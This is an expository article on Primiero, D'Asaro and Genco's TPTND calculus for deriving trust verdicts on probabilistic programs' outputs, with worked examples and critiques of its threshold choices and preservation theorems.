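# TPTND: Giuseppe Primiero's typed natural deduction for trustworthy probabilistic computations

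## What the calculus is for and how its statements read

Trustworthy Probabilistic Typed Natural Deduction, or TPTND, is a formal calculus for reasoning about programs that can give different outputs on different runs. It is mainly used to derive whether such a program's outputs are close enough to a stated distribution to count as trustworthy. Giuseppe Primiero, a logician at the University of Milan, developed it with Fabio Aurelio D'Asaro and Francesco Genco, fellow members of the university's LUCI Lab. Their 2025 article in the Journal of Logic and Computation, *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, sets out the full system.

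TPTND addresses a common situation in which someone can run a program as often as they like but cannot usefully inspect it, because the vendor keeps the source closed or because the program is a trained model whose internals explain little about its behaviour. They know, however, how its outputs ought to be distributed. One of the article's examples is commercial software that shortlists CVs. The buyer wants to know whether men and women appear on the shortlist in the expected proportions, and can only check by running the software, counting the results, and comparing the counts with the expectation.

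Counting and comparing is ordinary statistics, and the three logicians describe their notion of trust as a form of hypothesis testing. They add a written derivation. Every line records an assumed distribution, a process, an output and, for repeated runs, the number of runs, and every step follows a named rule. A reader who doubts the verdict can find the line they reject, though they must still take the raw run results on faith or repeat the runs. For a single output of a single program, the derivation is much longer than the one line a statistician would need for the same test. The argument for using it anyway is that the test can then be part of a larger chain of deductions, and that one can prove general results about such chains.

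Primiero and D'Asaro (2022) describe the check as "post-hoc". It uses the outputs the program has already produced as evidence and does not explain why the program behaves that way.

The calculus also assumes a fairly simple kind of program. In the article, a process has a finite list of mutually exclusive outputs, each with a fixed probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Processes are independent of each other. A coin fits this description. A program that learns between runs fits only if the user freezes it first, and a program that writes free text fits only after someone has sorted its texts into a finite set of labels.

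### From trusting messages to trusting outputs

Primiero came to the problem from computer security. In *A typed natural deduction calculus to reason about secure trust*, Primiero and Raimondi (2014) presented SecureND, a calculus for controlling access to resources. They wanted to prevent transitive trust. If Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, a naive system lets Alice trust Carol, whom she has never checked. The same problem arises in software installation, where a package from an approved repository may depend on packages from a repository that nobody approved. SecureND limits this with an explicit trust function, so that access does not pass automatically down the chain. In 2015, Boender, Primiero and Raimondi applied the idea to package installation in *Minimizing Transitive Trust Threats in Software Management Systems* and implemented the calculus in Coq, a proof assistant that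 checks formal proofs step by step.

(un)SecureND extends SecureND with negation. Primiero's *A Logic of Negative Trust* (2020) develops it most fully. Each agent has a profile, which is the list of statements she currently accepts. When Alice reads a message from Bob, she checks whether adding it would keep her profile consistent. If it would, she trusts the message and may pass it on. If not, she can either distrust the message and keep her profile as it was, or accept the message and "mistrust" whatever she previously held that conflicts with it. *Negative trust for conflict resolution in software management* (Primiero and Boender, 2018) uses such a logic to work out which packages a system should remove, and again translates the protocol into Coq.

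The logic is binary, so a message is either consistent with a profile or not. Primiero named this as its main limitation. The planned remedy was a probabilistic extension, which at that point meant scoring sources of information by how knowledgeable, popular and reputable they are.

TPTND is used to evaluate probabilistic programs. *Probabilistic typed natural deduction for trustworthy computations*, a short 2021 workshop paper by D'Asaro and Primiero, used machine learning as its example and treated trustworthiness as a safety property, meaning that a system produces nothing beyond what its designers intended, within a margin that allows for chance. A longer preprint followed in 2022 and the journal article in January 2025. The versions differ, so the article is the one to check derivations against. Italy's Ministry of University and Research supported the work, partly through a project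 called BRIO (Bias, Risk and Opacity in AI).

D'Asaro and colleagues call TPTND the probabilistic extension of the fragment of (un)SecureND that contains trust and its negation, distrust. In both systems, a derivation can establish trust only if a test is passed, but the tests differ. (un)SecureND tests whether a message is logically consistent with a profile, while TPTND tests the numerical distance between an observed frequency and a probability. TPTND also has no separate operator for mistrust. The Coq implementation covers only the deterministic language of (un)SecureND, and the 2025 article lists a Coq version for probabilistic computations as future work.

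The older line of work has continued separately. In *A logic for reasoning about (negative) trust under uncertainty*, Doneda, Genco and Primiero (2025) extended (un)SecureND to agents who hold opinions with varying degrees of conviction. They distinguish "user trust", which concerns one party's expectations of another, from "system trust", which concerns whether a system will fulfil its purpose, and they classify their own logic as dealing with user trust. TPTND fits much better under system trust, because it has no agents who believe or doubt one another.

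### Natural deduction and types

TPTND is a typed natural deduction system. Natural deduction is a style of formal proof in which each logical operator has rules for introducing it and rules for eliminating it. For example, the introduction rule for "and" lets a proof that has established both A and B conclude "A and B". The elimination rule lets a proof conclude either A or B from "A and B". Logicians in this tradition hold that such a pair of rules fully determines the operator's meaning. The premises of a rule are written above a horizontal line and the conclusion below it, so a full derivation looks like a tree with its final conclusion at the bottom. In most TPTND rule names, I marks an introduction, E marks an elimination, and the symbol after the letter is the operator.

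Types come from programming. In a typed language, `3 : Integer` means that the term 3 has the type Integer. Logicians often give the colon a second reading, in which the type is a proposition and the term is a proof of it. TPTND borrows the notation and gives it a third: the term is a process and the type is an output that the process gave. So

`toss : Heads`

means that somebody ran the process *toss* once and it came up heads.

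TPTND treats an output such as Heads as a type, though a programmer would call it a value. It does so because logical operators work on types. If Heads and Tails are types, then "Heads or Tails" and "anything except Heads" are types too, and the ordinary rules of natural deduction can apply to the outputs of programs.

### One coin and three kinds of number

A full statement in the calculus is a judgement. It has assumptions on the left, then the symbol ⊢ (the "turnstile"), then a claim on the right. The assumptions together form the context, for which the Greek capital Γ is the usual abbreviation. For a fair coin the context is

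`Γ = {x : Heads_0.5, x : Tails_0.5}`

and under it one can write three judgements that look alike and mean quite different things:

`Γ ⊢ x : Heads_0.5`

`Γ ⊢ toss_100 : Heads_~0.5`

`Γ ⊢ toss_100 : Heads_30/100`

The first statement is about a random variable, x, and involves no actual coin toss. The number 0.5 is the theoretical probability that the distribution in Γ assigns to Heads.

In the second, the subject is a process, *toss*, instead of a variable, and its subscript gives the number of runs. The tilde, which the article prints above the number, marks 0.5 as an expected probability, the share of heads that the distribution predicts for 100 tosses. It does not mean "approximately". The rule that produces this judgement, called "expectation", copies the theoretical value unchanged, so the expected probability of heads is 0.5 for three tosses or three thousand. Three tosses cannot actually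 produce heads exactly half the time, which shows why a later comparison has to allow some difference between the expected and observed values, and why the amount allowed should depend on the number of runs.

The third judgement records that 30 of 100 actual tosses of the coin came up heads, so the fraction 30/100 is a frequency. Replacing the fair coin in Γ with a biased one would change the first two numbers but not this one, because the count doesn't depend on the assumptions in Γ.

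In a TPTND derivation, the subject of each claim and the decoration on its number show what kind of claim it is. A variable with a plain number is a hypothesis, a process with a tilde is a forecast, and a process with an undecorated fraction or decimal is data. The article's introduction also gives a version of the forecast in which the distribution predicts 35% heads over 100 tosses. That prediction differs from the same data by 0.05, while the fair coin's differs by 0.20. The rules for the Trust operator derive a verdict from this difference, so any verdict on the data is relative to the distribution chosen as the reference.

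### What stands to the left of the turnstile

Assumptions come in two strengths, and a single subscript separates them. Suppose that a second coin, y, always lands the opposite way from the first coin, x. Then

`x : Heads ⊢ y : Tails_1`

is true: given that x has landed heads, y lands tails with probability 1. This is ordinary conditional probability, which a statistician would write P(Y = Tails | X = Heads) = 1. The assumption has no number attached because it supposes an outcome. An assumption with a number, such as `x : Heads_0.5`, supposes only that the outcome has a certain probability, and whatever stands on the right then depends on that probability. With nothing at all on the left, the judgement `⊢ y : Tails_0.5` states a plain, unconditional probability.

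The calculus has rules for building contexts, so a set of assumptions has to qualify as a distribution before anyone can reason from it. Construction starts from the empty set and adds one assignment at a time, on condition that the probabilities for the outputs of any one variable do not add up to more than 1. A fair die takes six additions of 1/6 each. One context can also cover several variables. The article gives a joint distribution for two independent coins, one fair and one that lands heads a third of the time:

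`{x : Heads_1/2, x : Tails_1/2, y : Heads_1/3, y : Tails_2/3}`

The four numbers add up to 2, which is fine, because the limit applies to x and y separately.

None of this helps the buyer of the closed program, who has no distribution to write down. For that case the calculus has a rule called "unknown", which assigns to every output the whole interval of possible probabilities. A coin that nobody has examined gets the context

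`Δ = {x : Heads_[0,1], x : Tails_[0,1]}`

so that Heads may have any probability from 0 to 1, and so may Tails, provided the two remain compatible. The buyer still has to list the possible outputs. Only their probabilities are open.

It would be natural to read the interval as "all values equally likely", and that reading is wrong. A person who held all values equally likely would have a definite forecast for the next toss, namely an even chance of heads. The unknown context supports no forecast. D'Asaro and colleagues rule out any inference from it by the ordinary deductive rules, and let judgements under it serve as premises in two places only: in the rules that introduce trust or its negation, and in a rule called Contraction, which replaces a range of candidate probabilities with one chosen value. What one can always do under an unknown distribution is record data. The judgement

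`Δ ⊢ toss_100 : Heads_30/100`

is perfectly good, and it is the typical starting point of a check. The opaque program supplies a judgement of this form, with Δ unknown. The person running the check supplies the other half, a transparent context Γ that describes how the program should behave. Keeping the two contexts apart is, to my mind's-eye reader and to any auditor, the most useful habit the notation enforces, since it stops the desired distribution from passing for a description of the actual program.

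### How it differs from other probabilistic calculi

Other logicians had already put probabilities into proof systems, which differ mostly in where they attach the number. Marija Boričić's probabilistic sequents attach it to the turnstile. In one version, the whole inference from Γ to Δ holds with probability at least 1 − nε, and in another, that probability lies in an interval. (TPTND also uses the letters n and ε, but Boričić's n multiplies a fixed error ε and does not count runs of a program.) Di Pierro (2020), in *A Type Theory for Probabilistic λ–calculus*, puts the number inside the program. A term there can be a weighted list of simpler terms, each with its own probability of being the result, and the judgements have no context in which to state an assumed distribution. TPTND attaches the probability to the output and the sample size to the process, so `toss_10 : Heads_3/10` and `toss_100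 : Heads_30/100` are different statements even though the frequency is the same. It also makes trust an operator with introduction and elimination rules, so "this frequency is trustworthy" can be derived and then used to derive further statements. D'Asaro and colleagues say that the earlier probabilistic systems lack these two features, explicit sample size and provable trust.

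## Testing one output: from sampled runs to a verdict

The person running a check first writes down the reference distribution. For a die that should be fair, this is the context Γ that gives each face a probability of 1/6. They then run the program, record how often the output of interest appeared, pool the results if the runs came in batches, choose a threshold ε(n), and apply a rule that gives a verdict of Trust or UTrust. This order is worth keeping because a finished derivation can look the same whether they wrote down the reference before or after collecting the data.

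### Recording and pooling the runs

Every run enters the derivation as a line of its own. D'Asaro and colleagues give the example of a die d with an unknown context Δ. Four throws come up 1, 1, 5 and 6. The "sampling" rule takes these four lines as premises, counts how many of them show a 1, divides by four, and concludes

`Δ ⊢ d_4 : 1_1/2`

The 1 after the colon is the face of the die, and 1/2 is its frequency.

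Four more throws come up 3, 1, 5 and 6, which is a frequency of 1/4. The "update" rule pools the two batches by weighting each frequency by its share of the runs. For batches of n and m runs with frequencies f and f′, the pooled frequency is

`f · n/(n+m) + f′ · m/(n+m)`

which in this case is 3/8. Although the article describes the calculation as a Bayesian update function, it involves no prior beliefs. Anyone who counted the 1s in all eight throws would get the same number. D'Asaro and colleagues treat the rule as shorthand for one longer sampling step, which is handy when the batches turn up in different parts of a derivation.

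### The rules for Trust and UTrust

Suppose that the reference distribution Γ gives output α the probability a, and that an opaque process u has produced α with frequency f in n runs. The rule that introduces Trust, labelled IT, is

```
Γ ⊢ x : α_a      Δ ⊢ u_n : α_f      |a − f| ≤ ε(n)
---------------------------------------------------- IT
             Γ, Δ ⊢ Trust(u_n : α_f)
```

The rule that introduces UTrust, labelled IUT, has the same first two premises, and its third is |a − f| > ε(n). One of the two conditions always holds, so every sample gets a verdict, however small, and the rules have no separate outcome for too few runs.

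The elimination rules lead from a verdict back to a statement about probabilities. From Trust, the rule ET returns the frequency together with the assumption that the probability of α lies in the interval [a − ε(n), a + ε(n)]. From UTrust, the rule EUT returns the frequency with the assumption that the probability lies in [0, 1] but outside that interval. Contraction can then reduce the range to one of its values.

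The ranges given by EUT and ET can include probabilities that fit the observed frequency poorly. With a = 0.5, ε(n) = 0.1 and f = 0.3, the verdict is UTrust, and EUT allows every probability below 0.4 or above 0.6. That includes 0.95, which explains a 30% frequency far worse than the rejected value of 0.5 does. D'Asaro and colleagues describe the range as the theoretical values that make f a fair frequency. An interval centred on f, here from 0.2 to 0.4, would fit that description, but the printed rule centres its interval on a. The problem is milder in ET. A frequency of 0.42 passes against a reference of 0.5, and ET then admits a probability of 0.6, against which 0.42 would fail.

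### Choosing the threshold

D'Asaro and colleagues leave ε(n) to the user, since a sensible value depends on the application. One option they mention is a 95% confidence interval, which is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true probability about 95% of the time. With the usual normal approximation, and centred on the reference, this gives

`ε(n) = 1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n)`

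For a = 0.5, the threshold is 0.31 at 10 runs, 0.18 at 30 and 0.10 at 100. Users can also replace the distance measure, for instance with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

In their worked examples, D'Asaro and colleagues compute the exact binomial interval from the observed count instead of using the normal approximation, and check whether it contains a. This interval is asymmetric around f unless f is exactly 0.5. For 8 successes in 30 runs, it goes from 0.12 to 0.46, which is 0.14 below the observed frequency and 0.19 above it. A single number ε(30) can't describe such an interval, and the width depends on f as well as on n. The examples therefore don't strictly apply the rule as written, although the symmetric threshold gives the same verdict in every one of them.

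### A die and a shortlist

In the die example, somebody wants to know whether an unfamiliar die is safe to use in a betting game. They look only at the 5, which comes up in 5 of 10 throws. The exact interval is [0.19, 0.81]. The fair value of 1/6, about 0.17, lies just outside it, and IUT gives

`Γ, Δ ⊢ UTrust(u_10 : 5_1/2)`

They throw the die 20 more times and get three more fives. The update rule pools these throws with the earlier ones, giving 8 fives in 30 throws and an interval of [0.12, 0.46]. The interval now contains 1/6, so the verdict changes to Trust.

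That verdict covers only the number of fives, so the die could land on 6 far too often, at the expense of 1, and still pass. A careful gambler would test the other faces too, but each extra test gives a fair die another chance to fail by bad luck. *A Typed λ-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs* (Genco and Primiero, 2023) instead defines a small formal programming language with an operator called `Trust?`, which compares the frequencies of all the outputs with the whole reference distribution at once and returns True or False.

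The shortlisting example works like the die. D'Asaro and colleagues sort the software's outputs into four classes (men and women, shortlisted and not), but their derivations use a single output, *female*. Against a reference of 0.5, a sample with 3 women out of 10 gives Trust, while one with 7 out of 30 gives UTrust. The frequency is only slightly lower in the second sample (23% rather than 30%), but a gap this large from 0.5 is less likely to arise by chance in a larger sample. They also consider a population that is 70% women, for which 3 out of 10 gives UTrust.

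| Sample | Reference a | Exact 95% interval | Distance from a to f | Symmetric ε(n) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fives in 10 throws | 1/6 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.23 | UTrust |
| 8 fives in 30 throws | 1/6 | 0.12 to 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.13 | Trust |
| 3 women in 10 | 0.5 | 0.07 to 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.31 | Trust |
| 7 women in 30 | 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.18 | UTrust |
| 3 women in 10 | 0.7 | 0.07 to 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.28 | UTrust |

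Comparing 7/30 with 0.5 makes sense only if n, here 30, is the number of people on the shortlist. The article's wording, sampling 30 CVs and shortlisting 7 from women, could also mean that the software read 30 CVs and rejected most of them. In that case 7/30 would depend on how many people the software shortlisted as well as on what share of them were women.

D'Asaro and colleagues also state that 2 to 9 women out of 10, or 10 to 21 out of 30, would pass against a reference of 0.5. Both upper limits are one too high. The exact interval starts at 0.555 for 9 out of 10 and at 0.506 for 21 out of 30, so neither contains 0.5. The correct ranges are 2 to 8 and 10 to 20. These are symmetric, as they should be when the reference is one half. The 21 is probably left over from their 2022 draft, which used a reference of 0.52. Against that reference 21 out of 30 does pass, but 9 out of 10 still fails.

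### How the check goes wrong

Small samples pass too easily. Suppose that women make up 30% of the software's shortlists in the long run, while the reference is 0.5. Working through the binomial formula with the exact interval, which the article does not do, gives the chance that this software nevertheless gets Trust:

| Shortlisted candidates | Counts that pass | Chance of Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 8 | 85% |
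| 30 | 10 to 20 | 41% |
| 100 | 40 to 60 | 2% |

With five or fewer candidates, no result can fail the test against a reference probability of 0.5. Even five men out of five gives Trust, so a vendor could hide a biased system by offering a short trial.

D'Asaro and colleagues accept that their rules will sometimes trust an untrustworthy process or distrust a trustworthy one. They say the probability of such errors is very small and can be made as small as one likes with a larger sample. The figures above show that it is not always small. A larger sample does make misplaced trust as unlikely as one likes, but not misplaced distrust, at least with the 95% threshold they suggest, which fails a trustworthy process about 5% of the time however many runs there are. For the probabilities of both errors to approach zero as the sample grows, ε(n) has to shrink more slowly than 1/√n or stay fixed.

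Genco and Primiero, by contrast, count any program as untrustworthy when n is too small, since nobody would call a coin fair after a single throw. On their account, trust gets stronger as runs accumulate. Their threshold is fixed. One toss gives a frequency of 0 or 1, which is 0.5 away from fair, so the coin fails unless the threshold is very large. The exact interval after one head runs from 0.025 to 1, which includes 0.5, so the coin passes under that method.

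A cautious user of TPTND can get results close to Genco and Primiero's without changing the rule. They decide the largest deviation they would accept, say 0.1, and set ε(n) to 0.1 minus the margin of error, 1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n). For a = 0.5 this is negative up to 96 runs, so nothing passes, and afterwards it rises towards 0.1. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. It puts the burden of proof on the program's defenders instead of its critics. It also avoids rejecting programs for tiny deviations when the sample is very large. At a million runs the usual threshold is about 0.001, so software that shortlists 50.2% women would nearly always get UTrust.

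Testing after every batch also biases the result if the tester stops on reaching the verdict they want. The gambler in the die example got UTrust, threw again, and got Trust. Collecting more data was reasonable unless they would have stopped at ten throws had the first verdict been Trust. The software with the true rate of 30% passes 88% of the time if it is tested after 10, 20 and 30 candidates and the tester stops at the first Trust, against 41% for a single test at 30. Someone hoping for UTrust can likewise stop at the first UTrust. A balanced program fails at least one of the three tests about 8% of the time, compared with 4% for the single test. The final derivation shows the pooled batches but not the verdicts the tester saw earlier, so the number of runs should be settled in advance.

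Contraction even lets a user choose the reference after seeing the data. In an example from D'Asaro and colleagues, an unknown coin lands heads once in 10 tosses. The exact interval is [0.0025, 0.4450], which excludes 0.5, so the coin is untrustworthy as a fair coin. They then use Contraction to assume that the coin lands heads with probability 0.3. That value lies inside the interval, so the same 10 tosses now give Trust.

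Any other value in the interval would also have worked. Users may choose any selection function, and D'Asaro and colleagues suggest maximum likelihood as a sensible one. It selects the value that makes the data most probable. If every probability from 0 to 1 is available, that value is the observed frequency. For example, when a die shows a 6 in 4 of 10 throws, Contraction selects 0.4. (The printed formula divides f by n, which gives this answer only if f is a count, but elsewhere f is a frequency.) A reference chosen this way is at distance zero from the data, so every process passes. The selected value is a fine estimate of the coin's bias, but it is useless for testing the coin until there are new tosses to compare it with.

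The calculus also has a separate pair of rules for Bayesian updating, which offer a more disciplined way to weigh several candidate distributions. The user must first state how probable each candidate is. Suppose a bag holds five coins: two fair ones, one that lands heads 80% of the time, and two that land heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it three times, and gets two heads. The probability that the coin is fair rises from 0.40 to 0.46.

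TPTND assumes that the runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and no rule checks that actual software behaves this way. Suppose a tester has ten shortlisted candidates and submits each CV ten times to get more data. If the software always gives the same result for the same CV, the derivation has n = 100 but only ten independent results, and a balanced program will get UTrust about a third of the time. A version change can cause the opposite error. Software that shortlists 30% women before a patch and 70% after it has a pooled frequency near 50%, so it passes. The update rule requires both batches to come from the same process, but the tester has to notice when they don't.

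Finally, people may disagree about the reference even when the data are perfect. D'Asaro and colleagues compare the shortlist with the gender distribution of the Italian population. An employer might reply that only 40% of the applicants were women. For 7 women out of 30, the interval is [0.10, 0.42], which excludes 0.5 but includes 0.4, so using the employer's reference changes the verdict from UTrust to Trust. A critic might answer that the job advertisement had discouraged women from applying. The rules don't determine which reference is right, because that depends on which definition of fairness one accepts, but the disputed number appears explicitly in Γ.

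The choice of how strict to be is also a matter of judgement. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2024) distinguish trust based on test results and the agent's expectations from trust that also depends on the agent's "pragmatic" background. The Trust operator uses results and expectations, so someone with more to lose from a bad program can express that only by choosing a stricter ε(n).

### Is this just hypothesis testing?

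A statistician could object that none of this needed a new calculus. Checking whether an exact interval contains the value a is an ordinary binomial test, Trust means that the test failed to reject the hypothesis, and the check can be misused in the same ways as any such test.

D'Asaro and colleagues concede that the rule "mimics in a certain sense" standard statistical inference, but they argue that a test inside a proof system can be combined with automated deduction. One can then prove, for instance, which steps preserve trust.

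The objection is right for a single output, because the Trust rule detects nothing that the binomial test would miss. The derivation keeps a tidy record, but it omits when the tester chose the reference and why they stopped sampling, which an auditor would also need to know. The case for the calculus therefore depends on longer derivations, where someone has verdicts on several outputs or programs and wants to know whether those verdicts carry over to the combination.

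## Combining outputs: which steps keep a verdict, and what is proved

TPTND's operators for combining outputs follow ordinary probability arithmetic. A user can calculate how often either of two outputs should appear, or how often two programs should both approve. D'Asaro and colleagues also state a theorem that Trust in the parts carries over to the whole for three kinds of step, but it is false for two of them.

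### The rules for +, × and →

The operator + means "or" and joins exclusive outputs of a single process. Its introduction rule adds their probabilities, and its elimination rule subtracts one of them again. For six throws of a fair die d, the rule gives

`Γ ⊢ d_6 : (1 + 3)_~1/3`

because 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. Frequencies add up in the same way, provided both counts come from the same throws. Adding 60% heads from one batch of coin tosses to 60% tails from another would give 120%.

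The operator × means "and". It joins outputs of two independent processes, which the notation writes as a pair. The introduction rule multiplies the probabilities and the elimination rule divides by one of them. In one example, a loaded die d shows 1 two thirds of the time and g is a fair die, so for 18 throws of both

`Δ, Γ ⊢ ⟨d, g⟩_18 : (1 × 2)_~1/9`

because 2/3 · 1/6 = 1/9. D'Asaro and colleagues then list 18 throws of each die, match them up in order, and find the pair (1, 2) exactly twice, as predicted.

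The × rule requires the two contexts, as the user has written them, to be independent. The calculus treats processes with different names as distinct and therefore independent, even if they are two classifiers trained on the same data. In one of the article's examples, program A outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, programs B and C both output 0. After a 1, each has an even chance of outputting 1. B and C each output 1 a quarter of the time, but both output 1 an eighth of the time, which is twice the product of their separate probabilities. TPTND gives the correct probability if the user includes the dependence on A in the context, but it can't detect that the dependence is missing if they leave it out.

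The operator → records such a dependence. Suppose that whenever a fair coin c lands heads, a second coin e lands tails 45% of the time. Then

`Γ ⊢ [x]e_1000 : (H → T)_[0.5]~0.45`

The 0.5 in brackets is the probability assumed for heads on c. The elimination rule takes a forecast for c as a further premise and multiplies to get 0.5 · 0.45 = 0.225. This is the share of runs in which c lands heads and e lands tails. The overall share of tails on e also includes any tails that follow tails on c.

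D'Asaro and colleagues note that the calculus cannot derive the sum of the two routes' probabilities, so the user has to read them off separate branches and add them by hand. One of their hand calculations is wrong. They give 0.625 as the probability that program C outputs 0 when programs A and B both output 1, but they also say that C must output 0 if B outputs 1, so the probability is 1.

### What happens to frequencies in the long run

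The main convergence result (Theorem 4.2) is that, with probability 1, the frequency of an output approaches its expected probability as the number of runs grows. In the proof, each run scores 1 if the output appears and 0 if it doesn't, so the frequency is the average score. This average converges to the expected value by the strong law of large numbers.

Theorem 4.4 extends this to compound outputs by induction on the number of rules used to build them. If two frequencies converge, so do their sum, difference and product, and their quotient if the divisor doesn't approach zero.

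Both theorems assume that the context describes the process correctly. An opaque program's frequencies therefore converge to its true probabilities, which may be far from the reference.

If the forecast for a process t assumes output α, and another process u actually produces α, Theorem 4.1 (deterministic substitution) lets the user replace the assumption with that run and keep the forecast. The proof considers each possible form of α and reduces compound outputs to simpler ones.

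The article has derivation rules, which a user applies, and "evaluation rules", which describe how processes run and how their results combine. By subject reduction (Theorem 4.6), a user who can derive the frequencies that enter an evaluation step can also derive the frequency that comes out. The proof applies the matching derivation rule to single runs and then counts the results with the sampling rule.

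That last step fails for ×, because the evaluation rule multiplies two frequencies while the sampling rule counts pairs. If two coins each land heads once in two tosses, the product is 1/4, but the frequency of double heads among two pairs can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. The article's second dice example has the same mismatch. In 24 joint throws, the first die shows 1 twice and the second shows 2 twice, so the product is 1/144, but the pair (1, 2) occurs once, a frequency of 1/24. The two numbers converge for independent processes, but anyone with a finite sample should count the pairs.

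### Does Trust in the parts carry over?

In Theorem 4.5 (output preservation), D'Asaro and colleagues claim that if every frequency entering a step is within ε of its probability, the resulting frequency is within ε of its own probability. The claim covers introducing ×, introducing → and eliminating →. They conclude in Corollary 4.7 that these steps preserve Trust, so a user who has tested the parts need not test the compound.

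D'Asaro and colleagues leave out +, because errors in the parts can add up. Suppose a die lands on 1 in 117 of 600 throws and on 3 in another 117. Each frequency is 0.195, which is 0.028 above 1/6 and just within the usual 95% threshold of 0.030. The frequency of "1 or 3" is 0.39, which is 0.057 above 1/3, and the threshold there is only 0.038. Their earlier preprint also claimed preservation for the elimination of +, but the 2025 article drops it. The claim fails for the same reason. If "1 or 3" is 0.03 too frequent and 3 is 0.03 too rare, then 1 is 0.06 too frequent.

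It keeps the claim for ×, and the proof depends on this inequality:

`|f₁·f₂ − a₁·a₂| ≤ max(|f₁ − a₁|, |f₂ − a₂|)`

In words, the product is never further from its expected value than the worse of its two factors is from its own. This is false in general, as the following example, which is not in the article, shows. Take two independent processes that should each output Pass with probability 0.9 and that each do so in 95 of 100 runs. Both gaps are 0.05 and the 95% threshold is 0.059, so both processes get Trust. For the pair, the product of the frequencies is 0.9025 and the expected probability is 0.81. The gap is 0.0925, which is above 0.059, so the pair gets UTrust. Recomputing the threshold for a reference of 0.81 raises it only to 0.077, which doesn't change the verdict.

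The theorem still fails if we count pairs instead of multiplying. With five failures on each side, both sides must pass in between 90 and 95 of the 100 pairs. Even at 90, the exact binomial interval starts at 0.82, so it excludes 0.81. This makes statistical sense, since two deviations in the same direction are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

A correct bound comes from rewriting the difference:

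`f₁·f₂ − a₁·a₂ = f₁·(f₂ − a₂) + a₂·(f₁ − a₁)`

Since f₁ and a₂ are at most 1, the gap for the pair is at most the sum of the two gaps. Here the sum is 0.10, close to the actual gap of 0.0925. The same formula shows that the article's inequality holds if one frequency is too high and the other too low, or if f₁ + a₂ is at most 1. It can fail when both outputs are common and their frequencies are both too high or both too low. This case is typical in reliability testing, where each component is supposed to succeed most of the time.

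Trust can be lost even when the inequality holds, because the 95% threshold depends on the reference probability as well as the number of runs. Suppose that two outputs each have an expected probability of 0.4 and each appear in 430 of 1,000 runs. Each gap is 0.030, just inside the threshold. The gap for the product is smaller, at 0.025, but it exceeds the threshold of 0.023 for a reference probability of 0.16, so Trust is lost.

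Eliminating → also multiplies two numbers, so the same counterexamples apply. Introducing → is safe because it copies the number unchanged. Eliminating ×, which the theorem doesn't cover, can be much worse than any of these because it divides. If a pair is expected at 0.05 and observed at 0.06, and one component is observed at its expected 0.1, the other component is calculated as 0.6 instead of 0.5.

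| Step | Effect on the numbers | Trust preserved, according to the article | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce + | adds | no | sum of the gaps |
| Eliminate + | subtracts | no longer claimed | sum of the gaps |
| Introduce × | multiplies | yes | sum of the gaps |
| Eliminate × | divides | not claimed | sum of the gaps, divided by the known part's frequency |
| Introduce → | copies | yes | same as before |
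| Eliminate → | multiplies | yes | sum of the gaps |

The mistake does not make the calculus derive false verdicts, because Corollary 4.7 is a result about TPTND and not one of its rules. To derive Trust for a pair, the user still has to apply the Trust rule, which compares the pair's own frequency with its own reference. A user who cites the corollary instead of applying the rule could reach a false verdict.

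The best substitute for the shortcut is to test the compound. If the tester ran the processes side by side and kept the individual results, not just totals, they can match up the two logs and count the pairs without new runs. Counting pairs also tests the independence assumption, which multiplying can't do. If two fair coins always land the same way, each coin passes and the product is the expected 0.25, but the frequency of double heads is about 0.5.

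If nobody can run the processes together, the user can divide the allowed error among them. To keep the combined error within 0.06, each process in a pair must stay within 0.03, and each process in a chain of five within 0.012. Because the 95% threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, cutting it to a fifth takes 25 times as many runs of every process. Dividing the error this way is valid only if the processes are independent.

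### Progress and the shrinking threshold

The last theorem, progress (4.8), is that either more runs will eventually lead to Trust or the process is untrustworthy. The proof compares the reference a with the program's true probability b, to which the frequency converges. If a and b differ by no more than ε, the frequency eventually gets close enough to a. If they differ by more, it eventually stays too far from a.

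This argument fixes ε at its value after the first n runs, but the Trust rule uses the threshold for the current number of runs, and the 95% threshold keeps shrinking. Suppose the reference is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.52. After 100 runs the threshold is 0.098, and the program gets Trust about 92% of the time. After 2,401 runs the threshold is 0.02, the size of the bias. After 10,000 runs it is 0.0098, and the program gets UTrust about 98% of the time. Both halves of the theorem can therefore be true of the same program, which passes early and later fails for good.

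With a constant threshold the proof works as intended, except in borderline cases where the bias exactly equals the threshold.

### A semantics of possible worlds

The theorems so far concern the calculus's own rules. Logicians also often define what a system's statements mean independently of its rules, and then ask whether the system derives exactly the true ones. *A possible worlds semantics for trustworthy non-deterministic computations* (Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2024) does this for the core of TPTND. Its "theoretical models" contain one world for each equally likely outcome, so a fair die has six worlds, and the probability of a 3 is the share of worlds in which the die shows 3. Its "empirical models" contain one world for each actual run, so an outcome's frequency is also a share of worlds. Trust holds if the two shares differ by at most ε(n).

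Kubyshkina and Primiero prove soundness, which means that whatever a user derives from a context is true in every model of that context. The proof goes rule by rule and covers the rules for contexts, random variables, sampling and trust, but not Bayesian updating or Contraction. Their version of the calculus also differs slightly, because they multiply an expected probability by the number of runs. What they call the expected probability of rolling a 1 in ten throws is therefore an expected count, about 1.6.

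Soundness doesn't guarantee a sensible verdict, since the threshold ε(n) comes from outside the semantics. In the main example, a die shows 1 once in 18 throws, and a normal approximation centred on the observed frequency gives UTrust. But a fair die shows 1 at most once in 18 throws about 17% of the time, and the exact 95% interval, 0.001 to 0.27, contains 1/6. The exact method that D'Asaro and colleagues use would therefore give Trust.

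Kubyshkina and Primiero also state the converse, that whatever is true in every model of a context can be derived from it (completeness). Their printed proof has a gap. They argue that a conclusion that does not follow from any single assumption in the context does not follow from all of them together. But "1 or 3 has probability 1/3" follows from two assumptions about a die and from neither alone. The overall probability of tails on a dependent coin looks like a counterexample to completeness itself, at least if conditional statements may serve as assumptions. Once a model fixes how often the coin lands tails after each result of the other coin, counting worlds gives the total, but TPTND can't derive that sum.

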